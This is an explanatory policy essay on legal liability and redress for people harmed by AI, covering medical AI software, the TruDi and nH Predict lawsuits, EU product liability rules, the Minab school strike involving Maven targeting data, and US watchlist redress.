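A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many American radiologists work for separate practices, and the hospital may deny responsibility for them. A patient could also argue that the hospital itself was careless. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes making health systems accountable for how they buy, test and secure AI and how they train staff to use it.

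Few binding rules specify what a hospital must do. A hospital that never tested the software on its own scans could point out that many others didn't either, which is a useful defence even though courts can decide that a common practice is careless. The patient would also have to show that a test would have revealed the problem, and a small local test can easily miss a modest shortfall in sensitivity.

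She needs records to prove any of this. Patients usually have a right to their medical records, but these may not include the log of what the software displayed, and the supplier may hold the only copy. Her lawyers can demand the log once they have sued, but they have to decide before then whether to take the case. American lawyers who work for a share of the compensation may turn down a case they can't assess.

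The hospital's contract with the supplier can also affect who pays. The patient didn't sign it, so it usually can't remove her claim against the software's maker. But suppose the contract caps the supplier's liability to the hospital at $100,000, and a court orders the hospital to pay the patient $5 million. The hospital would bear 98 per cent of the cost even if the software was mostly at fault, and the company that could fix the software would have little financial reason to do so.

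### The claim against the maker

American law lets people sue over a product's faulty manufacture, unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a patient's claim over AI software would probably concern its design or warnings.

One missed stroke doesn't prove that the software is defective, because software with an honestly advertised sensitivity of 93 per cent misses 7 strokes in 100 when it works as intended. In many states, a patient suing the software's maker would have to show that a safer design was practical. A lower alert threshold might have caught the stroke, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The patient would have a better case if the maker knew that its software missed far more strokes on one type of scanner, but the evidence for that would be in the maker's files.

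A warning in the manual may also defeat her claim, because makers of medical products generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Some American courts have doubted whether software is a product, and there she might have to prove that the company was careless.

Finally, she must show that a flag would have made a difference. The company could argue that the radiologist would have missed the clot an hour earlier too. The radiologist could argue that a flag would have drawn attention to it. Both arguments are plausible, and a patient who sues only the company or only the radiologist risks losing if the defendant blames the other.

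### When federal approval blocks a claim

Injury claims in the United States mostly rest on state law, but federal law overrides state law where Congress intended it to, a rule called pre-emption. A 1976 federal law prohibits states from setting safety requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury that finds a design unsafe is in effect setting such a requirement, so the law can block lawsuits as well as state regulations.

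Whether federal law blocks a patient's claims against a device manufacturer depends largely on how the device reached the market. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route because it was similar to an earlier device. The Supreme Court let the patient's claims proceed, reasoning that this kind of clearance does not set specific safety requirements for the device.

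*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, and its maker could not change the design in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court barred the state-law claim that the design should have been safer, because it would have added to the federal requirements. A patient can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty, but a violation is difficult to prove without the company's records.

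The argument for *Riegel* is that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped, while the FDA is supposed to consider both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to take away injured patients' right to compensation. Her objection seems especially strong for AI, since a problem may appear only after approval, when the software is used on new patients.

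Most AI devices, probably including this triage software, reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which would usually leave the stroke patient free to sue. It is less certain that patients can sue over devices authorized through the De Novo route, because the FDA can attach requirements specific to that kind of device.

### The new European rules

In the European Union she would find it easier to sue the maker. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, keeps the EU's existing rule of strict liability, so she does not have to show that anyone was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

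The EU's 1985 product liability directive did not mention software. The new directive covers software however a company supplies it, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers (The Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). It also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible.

A court will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* notes that the company can try to rebut the presumption. A court will also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

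That last rule could greatly help her prove a defect, because she can't inspect a neural network. It may not help with the 21 per cent chance that the delay caused her disability, because that uncertainty comes from the stroke rather than the software. The presumption about broken safety rules will also be weaker at first, because the AI Act's requirements for medical devices don't apply until August 2028, although a breach of the existing device rules could still count.

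The rules on updates are particularly useful for AI. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

These rules cover only products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. The old directive would still apply to software the hospital installed in 2025, although a substantial modification after the deadline could bring it under the new one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The patient may need the software's version history to find out which directive applies.

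EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and until they do, it generally doesn't bind private companies. By June 2026, only Hungary had finished. Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not even published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend strict liability to software. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so British law has not yet changed.

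The directive would not help a patient with a claim against a careless radiologist or hospital. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

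### The TruDi lawsuits

Two lawsuits in Texas show how hard it can be to obtain evidence. They concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, added AI that helps recognise parts of the anatomy and suggests a path between two points the surgeon chose.

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both allege that an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, led to a stroke. Ralph says the TruDi system misled her surgeon about the position of his instruments. Fernihough's lawsuit accuses Acclarent of accepting a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology, according to Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences,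 says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

In the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI to TruDi, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *অস্ত্রোপচারে এআই*, a Bengali account of a Reuters investigation. The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold. But surgeons may also have used TruDi more often after 2021, and reports to the FDA can be incomplete and aren't designed to establish causes. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether AI injured either woman.

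Ralph tried to get evidence before she sued. A trial court granted her an order against Acclarent, but in June 2024 an appeals court in Fort Worth told the trial court to withdraw it, in an opinion by Walker (2024), *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*. Acclarent did not have to provide a representative for questioning because her lawyer's statements did not meet the Texas requirements for a pre-suit deposition, according to Law360's *Texas Court* (2024).

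Asharq Al-Awsat reported that on 21 September 2026 Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals refused Acclarent's petition concerning redacted parts of documents in the litigation. The ruling did not decide whether the TruDi system was defective or caused an injury. In October, Integra LifeSciences (2026) was still promoting TruDi at a conference for surgeons.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Patients can also suffer harm when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Suppose the woman with the stroke needs several weeks in a nursing facility to learn to dress and wash herself, but her insurer stops paying after ten days. In November 2023, families of patients in similar situations sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care that the patients' plans should have covered.

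Federal Medicare law pre-empted several of the state claims. The claims for breach of contract and bad faith survived because UnitedHealth had said in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. DistilINFO reports that the judge also excused the families from completing the insurer's appeals first, finding that these were effectively futile.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how its nH Predict program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers documents about staff incentives, government investigations and the company's AI review board. It does not require the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program, because the judge did not consider them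 relevant to a breach of contract claim.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding justifies asking for the documents, but a higher denial rate alone doesn't show that the denials were wrong or that software made them.

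The case is not due to be ready for trial until about 6 December 2027, more than four years after the families sued, under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026). The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a larger group. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the premiums it files with regulators. The families opposed the request as too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

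The families propose several measures of damages, including the amount customers overpaid for their insurance. If the court accepts that measure, many people could recover part of their premiums, but this would be poor compensation for weeks of missed rehabilitation.

### Proposals for sharing the cost

There are four main proposals for changing who pays, and they would affect the stroke patient differently.

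| Proposal | What she would have to prove | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shared duties | That one of the parties failed in its own duty and caused her injury | Good if each party's duties match what it controls |
| Strict liability for makers | That the software was defective and caused her injury | Encourages makers to test, but not hospitals |
| No-fault compensation | That an error in her care caused her injury | Weak unless those with more injuries pay more |
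| Mandatory insurance | The same as now | Depends on what insurers demand |

In an autumn 2026 issue brief, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, argued for distinct duties for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. It said physicians should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). A separate AMA framework from October assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

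Those criteria are sensible, since making a radiologist pay for a fault in the training data would do little to correct it. But dividing responsibility can leave the patient with less compensation. Suppose a jury assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the maker, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to the radiologist, and the maker is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient would receive half of what she was awarded.

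The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, and has said it wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. On 9 November it adopted a policy to seek legal protection for doctors who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law could reduce the pressure to accept bad advice. But if the radiologist had carelessly dismissed the software's warning of the clot, the same law might stop the patient from suing him. It would be fairer to protect doctors who had a reasonable basis for accepting or rejecting the advice.

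Strict liability would make it easier for patients to bring claims against the software's maker, which usually knows most about how the software fails. It could also lead a company to lower the alert threshold until radiologists started ignoring the flags, because a missed stroke may lead to a lawsuit for millions while a false alarm rarely leads to one.

No-fault compensation would probably help the patient most, provided it covered missed diagnoses. New Zealand's scheme covers injuries from medical treatment and, in return, bars most lawsuits for compensation. Patients can be paid without proving that anyone was careless, but payments may be smaller than a successful lawsuit would bring. The patient might still fail to prove that the delay caused her disability, unless the scheme accepted a lower probability that it did. To preserve the incentive for safety, the scheme could charge makers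 and hospitals according to their injury records and publish what it learns from claims.

Mandatory insurance would ensure there was money to pay a successful claim, but it wouldn't make the claim easier to win. Insurers could make hospitals safer by charging lower premiums to those that test their software. But correlated errors would make this insurance hard to price, because one bad update could produce thousands of claims in the same year. A small insurer might go bankrupt just when patients needed it, so governments might have to require reserves or provide a backstop.

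### Notice, review and correction

A patient who doesn't know that software read her scan has no reason to ask for its log. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* lists disclosure of AI use among the most common subjects of the AI measures that US state legislatures passed in 2026. A general notice at admission that the hospital "may use AI" would give the stroke patient little information. Her record would help her more if it named the software and its version and stated whether the software had flagged her scan.

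A patient may want a person to check the software's result. California passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. This should make it easier for a doctor to disagree with the software, but it does not give the patient a right to a second opinion. The best check would be for a second radiologist to read the scan before seeing either the software's result or the first report. In an emergency, this would have to happen within minutes to affect treatment.

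Disputes over insurance also center on the need for human review. KFF reports that eight states passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone. The AMA wants insurers to disclose how their tools work and whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

A rule against relying on AI alone may achieve little if a doctor can satisfy it by signing a list of denials. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, also described by DistilINFO, alleges that an algorithm let doctors deny claims in large batches without reviewing each one. A stronger rule would require the reviewer to read the patient's records and give a reason the patient could challenge. Appeals also have to be fast, since a patient who wins after three months may already have left the nursing facility because she couldn't afford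 to stay. Insurers should therefore keep paying until someone independent has decided an urgent appeal.

Correcting a record can prevent further harm even if nobody receives compensation. US privacy law lets patients ask a hospital to amend their records. The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.

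The incorrect report that the stroke patient's scan was normal may already have reached her family doctor and insurer. Software that summarises her chart might repeat it, and the insurer might use it to question her need for rehabilitation. The hospital should send the correction to everyone who received the report and check that any summaries based on it are updated too.

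## Accountability and redress for people harmed by security systems

An injured patient can ask for her records and sue the hospital, but people harmed by armed forces or security agencies often can't do either. A father whose daughter died at the school in Minab wants to know what happened and wants someone to put it right as far as possible. So does an American woman who can't board a flight because software has matched her to a government watchlist.

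### The duty to check a target

The laws of war require attackers to aim only at military targets and to do everything feasible to verify what a target is, but they do not prohibit every attack that kills civilians. The duty to verify appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the duty is also binding as customary law.

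Which checks are feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. A crew under fire can check very little, but the planners of the Minab strike had a fixed building whose sports field anyone could see in commercial satellite images, and their own government chose the date of the attack. The US could have struck fewer places on the first day, or started with those that analysts had checked recently. It could have done so even if, as US officials could reply, nobody can recheck more than 1,000 targets in a few days and waiting might have lost them the element of surprise. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, said in the group's *Iran* (2026) that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

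The US government reads the rule more leniently and considers an attack lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief about the target. On that reading, legality depends on whether officers could reasonably trust a label that nobody had confirmed for years.

AI may raise this legal standard because it makes more checks feasible. Analysts might need weeks to compare 1,000 database entries with recent images and public websites, but software could do a first pass in hours. Palantir reportedly added such checks to Maven after the strike, so US forces would find it harder to excuse the same error in another war.

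### Whether the strike was a war crime

An attack can violate the laws of war without being a war crime. A war crime also requires that the person responsible had a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind qualify.

| State of mind of the person who approved the strike | Legal term | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the building was a school | Intent | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk that it was civilian and went ahead | Recklessness | Disputed |
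| Did not think of the risk, but should have | Negligence | No |
| Checked carefully and was still wrong | Honest mistake | No |

On 17 September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target to be more than negligence. It concluded that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

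Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. It found recklessness, but did not find that anyone knew children were inside. The same mission had made a graver accusation against Israel over its 2025 strike on Tehran's Evin prison, which it called an intentional attack on a civilian object (Al-Monitor, 2026).

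Just Security's analysis, written months earlier, concluded that an error caused by old data fell well short of a war crime. The disagreement is partly legal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have read this as excluding recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in cases about attacks on civilians, and Human Rights Watch takes the same view.

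Just Security was also writing before CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If commanders understood those warnings and went ahead to save time, that looks more like recklessness than negligence. They could answer that the warnings were about old entries, not about a school, and that the risk at any one site seemed small. But small risks add up over a long list. If 300 sites with old entries each had a 1 per cent chance of having become civilian, the chance that at least one had done so would be 95 per cent. An officer who bypassed the warnings for the whole list accepted that larger risk.

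The mission's conclusion is therefore plausible, but a criminal conviction requires much more than "reasonable grounds". Criminal blame also depends on what each officer believed. An officer who honestly thought Maven would flag old entries may have been careless rather than reckless, so misplaced trust in software can reduce criminal blame and create a responsibility gap.

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The White House did not address the report's reasoning, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

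### Who could face punishment

Under the Rome Statute's rule on command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a stricter test, in which the commander must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them, but the statute applies that test only to civilian superiors. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime. If the staff were merely negligent, command responsibility does not apply, although a commander who personally approved a strike can still be held responsible for that decision.

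The ICC has no automatic jurisdiction because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. Iran says it is considering taking the case there, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but the prosecutor could then investigate Iranian officials too. The UN mission's report also accused those officials of crimes against humanity during protests.

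Just Security considers American military law a more realistic route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence, even when it is only negligent. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty to update or verify the entry, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it. The article covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst. The father also has no power to start a case.

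Earlier mistakes mostly led to milder penalties. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty maps, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. After the 2015 attack on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime.

### What the father can find out

A state must investigate credible allegations of war crimes by its own forces. The US military began quickly, and Cohen reports that within a week an initial damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. An officer from outside Centcom then led a separate investigation and submitted findings in April. Centcom has held them since. It also restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets could not learn from them.

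A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. That may explain some of the delay, but not why Hegseth's advisers planned in October to wait until after the November elections, since an election date doesn't affect which facts would help an enemy.

Members of Congress have tried to make the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give that committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, The Straits Times reports, and the Senate's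 draft also seeks its release.

The House provision has two weaknesses. The 30 days start only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon was still calling it "ongoing" in October, although officials said it had been nearly finished for months. The provision also sends the report to a committee, so the father may never read it.

The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the defence bill in late November. Democrats won both chambers and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which makes disclosure more likely, though the administration could fight the subpoenas in court.

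American families have received more information about a strike a day later. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. In November the Army briefed at least three of the families on its investigation, and one relative said her meeting lasted about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. The Army hadn't made the report public, so its briefings show that officials can explain a death to a family without publishing everything they know.

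### Why American courts rarely help

The father could try to sue the United States, but sovereign immunity bars suits against the government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many negligent acts in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but two of the Act's several exceptions would almost certainly defeat his claim.

The combatant-activities exception excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combat activities in time of war. Another exception excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the foreign-country exception even though officials had made the harmful decision inside the United States. Proving that an analyst in Washington had neglected the database would therefore not help the father.

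Other Iranian families have lost a similar case. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of passengers sued the government and companies that helped make the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the combatant-activities exception applied even though Congress had not declared war.

Even if a claim survived, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about three civilians who died when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment. Their widows sought the accident report, but the justices let the Air Force withhold it without reading it themselves. The report became public decades later. It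 described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

The usual defence of these rules is that officers shouldn't have to worry about lawsuits in battle, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess them. This is persuasive when a crew has seconds to identify an aircraft, but less so when staff had years to correct a database entry.

Iran can also claim reparation on behalf of its citizens, because a state that violates the laws of war owes it in full. But the father would then depend on two governments agreeing. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. The European cases face a serious obstacle, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states are immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in war. An Iranian judicial official claimed that Iranian courts had awarded nearly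 $300 billion against the United States, according to Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states*. Those courts probably cannot collect most of that money.

### Whether he could sue the software company

Military suppliers have their own protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the aircraft's maker. His son had survived a crash at sea but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

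- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An AI supplier could meet these conditions more easily for some parts of its product than for others. Suppose officials approved a list of the databases that a targeting system reads and decided that the system need not check how old each entry is. A complaint about the missing check would then challenge the government's own choice, and *Boyle* would probably protect the company.

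The defence fits a trained model less well. Nobody writes down the rules by which the model recognises a tank, so officials can't approve them as they could approve a drawing of a hatch. A contract might specify 90 per cent accuracy instead, but that describes a result and leaves the design to the supplier. If the Pentagon bought an existing commercial language model, the supplier could find it even harder to show that the government had chosen the feature that failed.

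The condition about warnings gives suppliers a reason to disclose faults they have found. But it covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tested its model on old data would have nothing to disclose. Contracts could correct this by requiring suppliers to run specific tests and deliver the results.

Even if the *Boyle* defense failed, the supplier could rely on the reasoning in *Koohi*, which also protected the companies sued in that case. How far that protection extends depends on *Hencely v. Fluor*, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025. That case concerns a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan. The soldier who sued said the contractor had broken the military's instructions, so the case matters most for suppliers whose products depart from what the military ordered. The father would also have to prove that the software helped cause the strike,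 and the evidence for that is in classified logs.

### Condolence payments

The US military sometimes gives money to the families of civilians it has killed, without admitting liability. Commanders decide whether to offer it, and families cannot appeal a refusal. After the 2015 US attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, families received about $6,000 for each death.

Congress has set aside up to $3 million a year for such payments. The Pentagon paid nothing to families for 2020, a year in which it acknowledged killing 23 civilians. The father is less likely than most to be paid, because the payments are meant for people considered friendly to the United States, and sanctions complicate sending money to Iran.

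Governments have agreed to pay much larger sums when another state pressed them. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two countries settled in 1996, eight years after the attack. The United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, again without admitting liability. The settlement shows that hostile states can still agree on compensation, but families may wait most of a decade for it.

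### The traveller on the watchlist

The traveller has better options for redress, mainly because she is alive and an American citizen. She can apply online to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, with copies of her identity documents. Officials then check whether she is on the watchlist or resembles someone who is.

The redress programme works fairly well for a traveller who has the same name as a suspect. She receives a redress number to enter when she books flights, which helps screening software tell the two people apart. The programme may be less useful to a traveller whose face a camera mistook for someone else's, because a number attached to a booking doesn't change how a face recognition system compares images.

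Her position is harder if officials did put her on the list. For years, the programme would neither confirm nor deny in its letters that a person was listed. Thirteen citizens and permanent residents, including military veterans, challenged that practice in *Latif v. Holder*. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had violated their right to due process. The government had to tell them whether they were on the No Fly List, give them unclassified reasons where it could, and let them respond.

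Since the US government changed its redress procedure in 2015, a citizen or permanent resident who has been refused boarding can learn whether she is on the No Fly List, ask for a summary of the reasons and submit a reply. The summary may be incomplete, and officials may withhold it entirely if they say that any explanation would endanger national security. A federal appeals court upheld the revised procedure in 2019. The procedure doesn't cover most foreign travellers, or people who can fly but are searched every time because they are on another part of the watchlist.

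A chance to reply is most useful when the reason a person is given for being flagged is a fact. The NSA program that searched Pakistani phone records apparently flagged a journalist because his travels resembled a courier's, which he could easily have explained if asked. A risk score is harder to answer, because a traveller would need to know which facts raised it, whether they were correct, and how often people with similar scores turn out to be harmless.

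Human errors can also take years to uncover. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained her. She learned about the form only after more than seven years of litigation, in which the government repeatedly invoked secrecy. In 2014 a judge ordered officials to trace the mistake through their databases and correct it, but she won no compensation for those years.

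The traveller is also unlikely to receive damages. DHS policy forbids officers to arrest or search someone solely because of AI output, unless an official waives the ban, but it doesn't give her a right to compensation. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the government can't end a lawsuit by taking someone off the No Fly List if it might put him back. Officials therefore can't avoid every ruling by removing the people who sue.

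### Reforms that could work under secrecy

Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how Maven finds targets would help an enemy hide them. Telling a real suspect why she is on a list could expose an informant, and witnesses may speak more frankly to an investigator who keeps their statements confidential. These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not the general cause of the Minab strike, much of which newspapers have already reported.

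**Independent investigators** with security clearance could examine the secret records and write a public version. The Minab inquiry was partly independent because its head came from outside Centcom, but he had to submit his findings to the command he was investigating. An investigator should have the power to publish an unclassified summary, and a judge should decide disputes over particular passages. The team would also need software specialists and the original logs to reconstruct what Maven displayed and which warnings people bypassed.

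**Special advocates** would help the traveller most. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Britain has used them in some immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. An advocate could ask for a risk score's error rate or discover that an agent had ticked the wrong box. But once advocates have seen the evidence, they usually can't discuss it with the traveller, so they may not learn that she has an innocent explanation. The government should therefore have to tell her at least the gist of the case against her, as British and European courts have sometimes required.

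**Publication deadlines** should run from the date of the incident, so that nobody can postpone them by leaving an inquiry open. A limit of 180 days would have required a public account of Minab by 27 August. That seems achievable, since Centcom published a redacted report on the 2015 Afghan attack in less than seven months. An independent judge could grant extensions for specific reasons. Investigators might sometimes have to publish before they are certain, but they could say what remains unresolved and correct the report later.

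**A compensation fund** could pay families without requiring them to prove negligence or see classified evidence. At the lower rate from the Flight 655 settlement, payments for the 157 victims whom Airwars has named would total about $24 million. The administration asked Congress for $67 billion in extra funding for the Iran conflict, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Even doubled to allow for inflation, the payments would be less than 0.1 per cent of that request.

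Cost is therefore a weak objection to the fund. A more serious objection is that a government might pay families instead of explaining what it did. To prevent this, families should be able to accept the money without giving up their right to the investigation's findings. An administrator outside the military should decide who qualifies, and could pay Iranian families through a neutral bank so that the money does not pass through their government.
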